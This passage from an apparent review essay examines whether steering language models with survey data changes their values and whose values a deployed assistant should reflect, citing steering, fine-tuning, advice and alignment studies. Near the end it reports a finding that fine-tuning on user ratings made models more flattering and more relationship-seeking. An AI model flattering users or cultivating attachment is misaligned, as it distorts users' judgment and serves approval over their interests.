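The numbers support that only in part. If countries are about equally spread out on both axes, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit further along one axis is, on average, 0.47 units further along the other. The models moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the second axis for each unit along the first. This ratio also ignores signs, so it would be just as high if the models had moved along the second axis in the direction opposite to the human pattern. And with a correlation of 0.474, 78% of the variation between countries on one axis is unrelated to the other. Even if steering linked the two axes exactly as they are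 linked among countries, that link would be a problem for a researcher aiming at a country that is secular on one axis and close to survival values on the other.

A better test of fidelity is whether the side effects follow a pattern known from people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, pull against each other. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a version with 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next, and predicted how similar the steering directions for two values *k* steps apart should be:

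$$T = \cos(k \times 18°)$$

Neighbouring values should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart should be unrelated, and opposite values should have a similarity of −1. The team computed a direction for every value with seven steering methods, mainly in Qwen3.5 9B, and correlated the actual similarities between directions with the predicted ones.

Four of the methods build on average differences in activations, as Dang and colleagues did. In the base version of the model, their correlations with Schwartz's circle ranged from 0.27 to 0.51. The other three methods adjust the direction until the model gives the desired answers, and their correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.12, none of them significant. Both kinds of method promoted the target value about equally well, but only the first kind also reliably promoted its neighbours and suppressed its opposites. A study that checks only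 the target value would miss this difference.

All the correlations were lower in the instruction-tuned version. For the method closest to Dang and colleagues', the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Their three models were all instruction-tuned, so some of the entanglement they found may have little to do with human values.

The circle could also appear because arguments for benevolence and for universalism resemble each other in meaning. A model that represents text well would give them similar directions whether or not it had anything like values. Abootorabi and colleagues showed that the pattern remains when the texts are reworded, but rewording preserves meaning, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation. Their finding that steering one value changed choices about others is harder to explain this way.

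### Training on surveys, testing on judgments

If a model's survey answers and choices draw on the same values, training it to answer differently should also change its choices. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, using Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten basic values, for example about enjoying high standards or wanting to think independently, and had each model rate them from 1 to 6. Taking one value at a time, they changed all its ratings to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They trained a control version the same way on the unchanged ratings.

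They then tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. GPT-4o labelled each post with a value and the verdicts that high or low commitment to that value would suggest, and two human raters mostly found the labels reasonable.

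The score is a weighted sum of the changes in the probabilities of three verdicts, compared with the control. The weights are 1 for "low commitment", −1 for "high commitment" and 0.5 for the remaining verdict. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the high verdict to the low one raises the score by 20.

| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
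| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Average, weighted by number of posts | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

So training on a questionnaire can change judgments about situations that don't resemble a questionnaire. Most of the changes are small, since Llama's average of 10.6 corresponds to a shift of about five percentage points from one verdict to its opposite. The changes also vary greatly between models. The training changed the survey ratings for conformity, but that change did not carry over to the judgments in any of the three models.

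The first version of the paper, *Survey-to-Behavior*, reported substantial shifts in behaviour. The revised version describes the transfer as depending strongly on the model and the value, which fits the table better. It also includes a test in text-based adventure games, where training a model to care less about achievement had the clearest effect, perhaps because the games reward achievement directly. Training a model to care less about power had mixed effects.

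Nie and colleagues also tried activation steering with the same material, and it barely changed the verdicts, with average gains from −0.8 to 1.2. An intervention inside the model may therefore not reach deeper than one on its answers, although the result depends on how well the team chose the layers and strengths.

All of these results come from lowering a single value. Nobody in the study tried to match a population, and lowering a model's regard for security is a much cruder change than making its judgments resemble those of Vietnamese people.

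Mazeika and colleagues' figures for how GPT-4o trades off lives in different countries did not hold up under a different rating scale. The same researchers proposed training a model's choices directly to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each choice between two outcomes, they draw citizen profiles from census data, with details such as age, gender and occupation, and a language model votes as each citizen. If 14 of 20 citizens prefer the first outcome, the model is trained to prefer it with a probability of 0.70. This method preserves the disagreement in the assembly, which training on one answer per country discards.

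It targets choices, so it avoids the doubtful step of inferring behaviour from questionnaire answers. But the citizens are personas, which flatten and stereotype the people they represent. A model could match every one of the assembly's votes and still vote very differently from real people with those profiles, and only a vote by real people could reveal the difference.

### Advice to users from different countries

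The studies of dilemmas and Reddit posts intervene inside the model or retrain it, but ordinary users can only tell it about themselves. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested how this affects Claude Sonnet 4's answers, using 55 WVS questions on which countries differ widely. Claude answered each one five times as a survey question, and also answered it as a request for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son has just come out and whose own parents disapprove.

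On the survey questions, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least with Libya's (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answers fell outside the range of the 90 country averages. Pourdavood concludes that Claude takes positions that no human population holds. This is true of averages, but it makes Claude seem more unusual than it is, because many individuals can hold a position that no country averages. For example, Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10. The highest country average was 9.02, which suggests that many people in that country also answered 10.

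Pourdavood added a sentence to the requests for advice saying the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Japan, Nigeria and Egypt. Another copy of Claude then used the original survey scale to rate the position each reply implied. The average shift was close to zero for every country and not significant for any.

That average is a weak test, because a high number means a permissive answer on some questions and a restrictive one on others, so two shifts toward Egypt could cancel out. It is more informative to count how often the advice moved toward or away from a country's survey average. Across 545 pairs of question and country, the advice's rated position stayed the same in 407 (75%), moved toward the country's average in 83 and moved away from it in 55. There may be a slight pull toward the country, but some of the changes are probably chance, since Claude gave only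 one reply per prompt, with the randomness of its wording at the maximum.

How Claude gave advice also varied little by country. It described several views and leaned toward one in 61% of replies, and gave a clear recommendation in 30%. It left the decision to the user's culture or values in only 3.5%. It was most direct on gender and family, giving clear recommendations in 80% of replies.

Pourdavood did not add the country to the survey questions, so the study can't show whether Claude's answers would have changed while its advice stayed the same. The nearest evidence is Wedgwood and colleagues' test of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which stating the user's country closed 6% of the gap. Pourdavood did test Claude without the instruction that introduced the survey. Claude refused 44% of the questions without the instruction and 15% with it, but it gave almost identical answers to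 the 33 questions it answered in both conditions.

Jeripity Venkata found a larger shift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave less individualist advice to users who said where they were from. Both results can be true, because advice to a woman facing an arranged marriage can give more weight to her family's feelings without changing its position on whether parents may choose a husband. That change would show up on a scale from collectivist to individualist but not on a survey scale.

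Both studies also rely on a language model to rate the advice. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several models rate how strongly texts support or oppose a value, from −10 to 10. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed on whether the text was for or against the value. The figure fell to 29% when the models ranked texts against one another. Pourdavood's ratings look more reliable, since a human reader agreed closely with them on a sample of 40 replies, but this kind of noise can easily hide a small shift in advice.

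Pourdavood attributes Claude's firmness to its constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. The study tested only Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave very similar survey answers. It didn't include a comparable model trained without a constitution, so the data can't separate the constitution's effect from the effects of the training text or human feedback.

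### People's own answers and choices

We can't fairly expect a steered model's choices to follow from its survey answers if people's choices don't follow from theirs. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected survey answers and choices from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* The participants filled in two standard values questionnaires. They also answered questions about concrete situations they considered realistic and important in their culture, and ranked the values behind each response.

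The questionnaires predicted these rankings only slightly better than chance. When a person had ranked one value above another in a situation, their questionnaire put the two in the same order about 53% of the time. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because a language model matched the values participants selected to Schwartz's ten, and its errors pull the figure toward 50%. But participants' priorities also changed with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice, and gave self-direction three times the weight of conformity on personal life choices.

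People with different values could also give similar answers. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. A model steered to give that answer would match both participants, and its answer would not show whose values it resembled.

Surveys look much less useful in these results than in Dang and colleagues' Vietnamese data, where answers about God correlated 0.65 with choices. Dang and colleagues' dilemmas covered the same subjects as the survey questions, whereas Yao and colleagues tried to go from general values to particular cases. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, cite psychological research from 1977 which found that people's attitudes also predict their behaviour best when researchers measure both at the same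 level of detail. A model that matches Koreans on a question about obedience in children may therefore be a fair guide to Korean choices about children's obedience, but the match gives little reason to expect it to predict their choices about elderly parents or overtime.

Yao and colleagues asked participants about their own values and, separately, about what their community expects. When models were told to answer as members of a culture, their answers were nearly always closer to the community expectations participants reported than to participants' own values. Steering may therefore reproduce what members of a culture think their culture values better than what they privately value.

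Recent models also prioritize values differently in questionnaires and concrete cases. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a questionnaire and then with situations in which two values conflict. In the situations, all ten models gave tradition and benevolence higher relative priority than in the questionnaire, and nine gave power and conformity lower relative priority.

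Prompts could easily redirect these choices. Giving a model the role of someone on one side of the conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist, moved its response in the expected direction in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to let pleasure govern everything it did, pleasure rose from last place to first. The prompt nearly dictated that result, so it is weak evidence of a change in values. When the team asked the models to speak well of power and conformity, the replies were still slightly negative on average, so a model can act on a value when told to without endorsing it.

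VISTA comes closer to capturing an underlying value, though for individuals rather than populations. Xu, Adams and colleagues used the WVS answers of American and British respondents to train a program that compresses each person's answers into 32 numbers. A second program turns those numbers into a steering direction for Llama 3 8B. Answers to about eight well-chosen questions out of 131 gave 94% of the improvement achieved with a person's full set of answers. The main difference between people's steering directions corresponded to religious traditionalism, and the steered model's placement of unseen respondents on that axis correlated 0.73 with their real positions.

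These few answers predict many others, which suggests that the answers share causes and that a model can use those causes. But in a second survey, steering made the model 3.7 percentage points less accurate where a person held the majority view, because it pulled the model away from answers it already had right. VISTA's tests cover only survey answers and written opinions on survey topics, and Xu, Adams and colleagues say that its effect on concrete dilemmas is unknown.

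### What would show that the values moved

Dang and colleagues did change latent values, if the term is defined broadly enough to include answer probabilities. The more interesting claim is that steering changes something inside a model that its survey answers, choices and advice all depend on. A convincing test would steer the model with survey data alone, then observe its choices on other subjects without mentioning the country in the prompt. Nie and colleagues' Reddit test comes closest, and it found a real but inconsistent effect.

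Those choices should be compared with the population's own choices. A country's survey position is a poor substitute because people's answers are only loosely connected to their choices. Much of the necessary data exists. Dang and colleagues have data from 65 Vietnamese people who answered the survey questions and also chose between the options in the dilemmas, and Yao and colleagues have both questionnaires and responses to situations from hundreds of people. Steering a model with people's survey or questionnaire answers and scoring it against the same people's responses to the dilemmas or situations would test the claim directly.

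Two controls would help rule out simpler explanations. The first is steering with a direction of the same size that is unrelated to values, since any disturbance might make a model less decisive and so move it toward the middle of the map. The second is using a direction or training set from the wrong country. In Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning study, models kept most of their improvement even when the prompt named the wrong country, and an improvement in a model's choices could also not be specific to the target country.

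A steered model should also keep its new position when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues' fine-tuned model usually gave up its character's false beliefs under challenge. If a model steered toward Vietnamese values recommends deferring to one's parents but drops the advice as soon as the user objects, the steering has probably changed little beyond the model's first answer.

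## Whose values a deployed model should reflect

Researchers can measure how closely a model's answers match a population's survey answers, but those measurements cannot determine whether the model should match them.

Suppose 80% of survey respondents in a country say that homosexuality is never justifiable. A 24-year-old man who lives there tells an AI assistant that he is gay, that his parents don't know, and that they have begun introducing him to possible wives. He asks what he should do. The assistant's reply could follow the values of his country, the average values of humanity, a minimal set of rights that almost everyone accepts, principles chosen by the developer, or his own wishes.

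### The values of the population served

The philosopher Iason Gabriel sets out much of the case for local values in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Shared moral beliefs help a community cooperate. Evidence and argument also won't settle some disagreements about how to live, so building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it. A model that follows principles its own society endorses largely avoids this. Americans already judge algorithms this way, as when critics of software that recommends parole decisions objected that it departed from the ideas of fairness behind American criminal justice.

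Local adaptation is clearly right for many requests. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, mention that WebGPT, an early system, gave mainly Western and American references when asked what a wedding looks like. Users in Lahore would lose nothing if the answer described a Pakistani wedding instead.

The man's question is harder because most of the 80% are giving an opinion about other people's lives. Gabriel warns that a system that simply counts preferences about how others behave, including beliefs about their sexuality, can restrict those people's freedom. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. The man may have learned to expect so little that he asks only how to get through a wedding.

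Gabriel thinks following a society's own principles works only up to a point. Some oppressive practices have wide support. Decent groups that each follow their own moral common sense still come into conflict, and a global technology is hard to divide by country.

People's survey answers are also weak evidence of how they want a model to treat someone. Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask whether homosexuality can be justified, but not how a doctor, a teacher or an assistant should answer a gay man who wants help. A mother who answers "never" may still want her own son to get calm and safe advice, or she may want the assistant to send him to a cleric.

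The replies that Yao and colleagues collected for concrete situations are closer to what a developer would need, and participants also listed replies that would be inappropriate. But a developer who wanted to follow local values would still have to choose between what people themselves value and what they believe their community expects. In the man's country, the two might differ a good deal if people privately mind less than they think their neighbours do.

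### Guessing values from language or place

To apply a country's values, an assistant first has to decide which country a user belongs to, often from language and location alone. Wedgwood and colleagues ask whether speaking a language implies anything about a person's values, and leave the question open. Someone who writes in Arabic may live in Amman or Stockholm and may be Muslim, Christian or neither. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues count such guesses as a form of profiling, which sorts people into categories without their consent.

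An assistant that correctly guesses a user's country can still be wrong about the user's values, because the people who ask a particular question are not a random sample of the country's population. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 users in the man's country, of whom 800 share the majority's view of homosexuality and 200 reject it. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second ask for help with being gay, the assistant receives 8 such messages from the first group and 20 from the second. So 71% of the people asking reject the majority view, compared with 20% of all users. The rates are made up, but the share among people asking will exceed 20% whenever those who reject the majority view are more likely to ask.

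The man could still be one of the eight. He may be devout and believe that acting on his feelings would be wrong. If so, advice that assumes otherwise would not help him either. The assistant can ask him what he believes.

His location is still relevant to which laws apply to him, whether he could rent a flat alone, and how his parents are likely to react.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a single model could represent people who disagree. The table applies each to the man's case.

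| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What it could mean for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | If the model judges homosexuality, it tells four in five men like him that it is never justifiable |
| Steerable | Gives an answer that faithfully reflects a chosen attribute, such as a culture or a value | The reply depends on whether someone has chosen his country, his religion or his own values |
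| Overton | Gives the whole range of reasonable answers | The reply sets out several views or courses of action |

In symbols, if *P<sub>M</sub>*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *P<sub>G</sub>*(*y* | *x*) is the share of population *G* that gives it, distributional pluralism requires

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

Matching a population's distribution of answers is the right standard for simulating a survey, and most measures of the gap between model and population use it. It is a strange standard for advice, because two people with the same problem could get opposite replies by chance. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matched this way voices common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. They also ask whose distribution a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, but do not answer the question.

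Steerable pluralism avoids the lottery but does not specify who steers the model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism, because in both cases a model takes on a perspective that someone has specified. For the man, it matters whether his government, the company that runs the app, or he himself specifies that perspective.

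Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A view held by 80% easily qualifies, so the man would read that his orientation can't be justified, presented as one reasonable view among several, unless the developer ruled that view out. Sorensen and colleagues allow extra restrictions, such as safety, which somebody has to choose.

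The result looks better if the model only addresses what he asked, which was how to deal with his parents. Reasonable answers then include confiding in a sibling first, refusing the introductions without giving a reason, delaying until he can support himself, and telling his parents the truth. Giving several answers is technically feasible. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to do it, whereas an earlier system combined several models that each represented one community.

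### The average of humanity

Liu and colleagues argue that no model can match every country at once, and suggest that a model should ideally match the average distribution of human responses. This goal is attractive because it favors no country.

But there are several ways to take an average. If the 66 countries in their data count equally, China's 1.4 billion people and Uruguay's 3.5 million each get 1.5% of the weight. If people count equally, smaller countries hardly affect the average, because China and India together hold over a third of humanity. Choosing between these averages therefore means taking a position on whose values count.

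An average may also be useless as guidance. Countries differ widely on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and a global average would not help an assistant decide what to say to the man.

Voting directly on the replies would raise a problem that Gabriel takes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Suppose humanity divides into three equal groups that rank three policies for such messages as follows.

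| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Side with the parents | Stay neutral | Support the son |
| B | Stay neutral | Support the son | Side with the parents |
| C | Support the son | Side with the parents | Stay neutral |

Groups A and C prefer siding with the parents to staying neutral, A and B prefer staying neutral to supporting the son, and B and C prefer supporting the son to siding with the parents. Whichever policy a developer adopts, two thirds of humanity would prefer one of the others. Real opinions need not form such a cycle, but the theory shows that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. A vote would also count people's opinions about the lives of others, just as a national majority does.

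### A minimum of shared rights

Gabriel sees the task as finding principles that people with different beliefs could all accept as fair, perhaps for different reasons, rather than finding the true morality and building it into a machine. One candidate is human rights, which writers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have all defended. Most people also agree that everyone deserves some protection from violence.

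This minimum forbids an assistant from helping anyone hurt the man. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage, so he can refuse one on grounds that don't depend on his being gay. Many governments dispute whether the minimum protects his sexuality itself.

The main objection is that human rights don't determine most of what a model should say, such as whether the man should tell his mother. Gabriel points out that rights against interference have wide support but give little guidance on what to do, while rights to goods such as health care and education give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, and nobody has fully worked out what they require of an assistant.

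Agreement on values can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics codes in which the codes converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles meant and whom they covered. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation.

Gabriel also proposes asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society, an idea the philosopher John Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most. If they considered the man's message, they would know they might be the son, so it's hard to imagine them choosing an assistant that sides with the majority against him. They might also be the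 parents, so they would want it to treat the parents with some understanding. This method gives a clearer answer than a list of rights does, but nobody can hold the vote, and anyone who imagines the result may well attribute their own opinions to the voters.

### Principles set by the developer

Someone has to choose a model's default values, and the developer is at least identifiable. If the developer publishes its principles, outsiders can compare them with what the model does. The developer can also protect people whom a local majority would not. A gay user in a hostile country may be better served by a fixed commitment to treat users with respect than by any method that bases the model's values on his neighbours' views.

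The objection is that nobody chose the developer to decide a model's values. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues write of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers have often tuned models on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines written by a few researchers. Since models' default positions lean toward those of a small set of mostly Western countries, one company's choices could spread those countries' values to hundreds of millions of people.

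The same default, repeated over years, may make societies' values more alike. This is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one to worry about. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites evidence that people seldom adopt moral advice when the model justifies it badly. Both findings concern individual decisions, so they don't settle whether societies' values become more alike.

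An assistant with an imported default that favors openness and independence might urge the man to come out to his parents, and he could lose his home or attract the attention of the police. The assistant would have made wrong assumptions about families, money and the law, which it could correct by learning more about his circumstances, without adopting the majority's opinion of him. This kind of correction addresses much of the worry about exporting values, but not all of it. His parents may believe that a son's marriage is the family's decision, and an assistant that treats it as his alone is siding against them.

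In the later paper *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that a model should follow principles that result from a fair process that can be justified to the people the model affects. On this view, the legitimacy of a developer's principles depends on how the company chose them, so a good list written in private is not enough.

### Each user's own choice, within limits

If neither a country nor a company should decide for the man, perhaps he should. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues define personalized alignment as making the probability of each token *w<sub>t</sub>* depend on information *U<sub>i</sub>* about user *i* as well as on the text so far:

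$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$$

This respects his control over his own life, and it lets one model serve people with incompatible values without ranking them.

The proposal sets limits in three tiers, and a lower tier can't override a higher one. The law forbids some things, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own restrictions, and users can adapt whatever those restrictions leave open. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) put forward an earlier version of these tiers.

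Under that order, the top tier could forbid the help the man is asking for if the law punishes homosexuality or bans speaking well of it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues mention international rights frameworks alongside national laws, but they don't say which prevails when the two conflict. Letting users choose within legal limits can therefore reintroduce the majority's view through legislation.

Personalized models may also reinforce what a user already believes. Minorities may have to do the most work to adapt a model, because the default fits them worst. Personalization requires data about users, and a stored profile recording that a man is gay could endanger him if his family or the police obtained it.

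User choice also does little to resolve conflicts between users. The man's father might ask the same assistant how to make his reluctant son marry. A model that adopted each user's values would help them both, so the limit on helping the father has to come from something else, such as the minimum of rights.

Yao and colleagues defend aligning models to culture, as a level between universal rules and the individual. They argue that individual preferences can't settle how to behave when relationships and shared expectations matter, and that collecting enough data on every user is expensive. The first argument is sound, since advice about parents has to consider what parents expect. The second is weaker now that Xu, Adams and colleagues have steered a model toward individuals using only about eight answers from each. Their approach also involves less guesswork than assuming that a user holds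 the average values of his country.

### Whether a cultural match helps users

If matching a user's culture made an assistant clearly more useful, that would count in favour of following local values. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *AI models as cultural beings*. They compared versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT with the same versions of ErnieBot, a Chinese model. Newer models have since replaced all four. The ErnieBot models largely reflected Chinese values, unlike DeepSeek's models in Luther and Brown's test.

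In an experiment, people who worked with a model from their own cultural background came up with more useful solutions to creative tasks, but not more novel ones. The benefit appeared only when the task was local. Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to a stronger sense of flow, or absorption in the work, and report the same pattern in a field study based on reports from supervisors and their subordinates.

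The match came from using a different model, ErnieBot, which probably knows more about China as well as sharing more of its values. The benefit was confined to local tasks, as one would expect if it came from local knowledge. The study is therefore stronger evidence for using models that know a place well than for using models that hold its people's opinions.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people only marginally preferred a model fine-tuned on their own ratings to one fine-tuned on everyone's. The study went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated models' replies two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, a version prompted with the person's details, a version fine-tuned on that person's past ratings, and a version fine-tuned on everyone's ratings together. Participants preferred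 both fine-tuned versions to the other two.

This looks like support for the average of humanity, at least as represented by a sample that leans Western and English-speaking. But the ratings may have little to do with values, since people with opposed values can easily agree that a reply was clear and correct. Yao and colleagues examined the comments people left in the original study during conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments cited agreement on values as a reason for preferring a reply, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% accuracy.

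Fine-tuning on ratings also made the models more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in short conversations, which is a reason to be cautious about using their ratings to determine how a model behaves. In a survey, participants preferred being asked what they want to having it inferred from their demographics or chat history. That counts against an assistant that guesses the man's values from his location.

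Akbulut and colleagues' trial at Google DeepMind comes closest to his setting. For five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's model had no information about them, a second group's had access to their earlier conversations, and a third group's had a summary of a long questionnaire about their background, personality and life events. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how useful, competent and close the model seemed. Akbulut and colleagues planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a small benefit from personalization. Personalization did change how people took advice and what they disclosed about themselves, which matters when the disclosure could be dangerous.

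None of the three studies compared an assistant steered toward the values of the user's country with an unsteered one, though this comparison would be simple to run. So far, there is only indirect evidence that users benefit when an assistant matches their country's values.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Companies currently make most of these decisions, within whatever limits governments set. Anthropic published its rules for Claude in January 2026 as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Under these rules, Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it within what the operator permits.

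This leaves considerable room for adapting to a population. Operators can give Claude a persona or keep it off certain subjects, and Claude should generally comply if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. They can also switch off its default of balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example for debate practice. An operator in the man's country could probably restrict Claude to homework help and have it decline his question. Claude may refuse instructions that conflict with its values, and users have some entitlements that operators can't override. The absolute prohibitions cover catastrophes and grave crimes, such as helping to make mass-casualty weapons, and don't mention culture.

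Askell and colleagues add that operators and users supply context that changes which action is best, without changing the norms by which Anthropic judges Claude's behaviour. On this view, the man's country would be a reason to warn him about the law and his family's likely reaction, but not to think less of him. In the constitution, they also ask Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term wellbeing. Their clearest instruction on guesswork is that Claude should avoid unfounded assumptions about a user's age based on indirect evidence. The same caution would make sense for nationality and religion. In Pourdavood's test of an earlier Claude, naming the user's country seldom changed the position behind its advice.

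Anthropic wants people "across the political spectrum" to see Claude as fair, according to a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. That spectrum differs from country to country, so an answer that seems balanced in Boston may seem radical in Amman. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks who has authority over the constitution, since Anthropic expects to revise it but doesn't say who is in charge of changes or has to approve them.

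In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that won broad support. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own constitution, and the public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The exercise gave a say only to Americans, whose values models already match comparatively well.

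In 2025, OpenAI consulted a wider group, asking more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model replies. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and adopted some of the resulting proposals for changes but rejected others. Such exercises ask people directly how a model should behave, which a values survey does not. They are still advisory, because the company picks the questions and decides which results to accept.

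The 2025 versions of the Model Spec ranked instructions much as Anthropic does, with OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. By default, models were to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and not push users toward any of them, but a user could ask the model to argue for a particular view. This comes close to Overton pluralism by default and steerable pluralism on request, with OpenAI setting the limits of both.

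### What governments require

In July 2025, President Trump ordered United States agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that must not skew a model's answers. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This seems to allow steering a model toward a population's values at a user's request, but not in secret. The order doesn't directly control what companies offer the public.

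Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power or national unity. The state defines these values without using surveys. Where Chinese survey respondents disagree with the government, a model may be unable to both match their answers and comply with the rules. The measures also require providers to prevent discrimination, and they list ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health as grounds, but not sexual orientation.

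Some governments fund their own language models. Singapore's national AI programme develops SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland released Apertus in September 2025. National institutions can influence the training data and defaults of such models, but don't have that influence over Claude or ChatGPT. However, the regional models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested were no better than general ones at forecasting local opinion.

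A model can have national sponsorship without following national opinion. The developers of Apertus wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" to guide its answers on contested subjects, based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. Swiss values shape the model through this charter, and the developers had to decide which ones to include.
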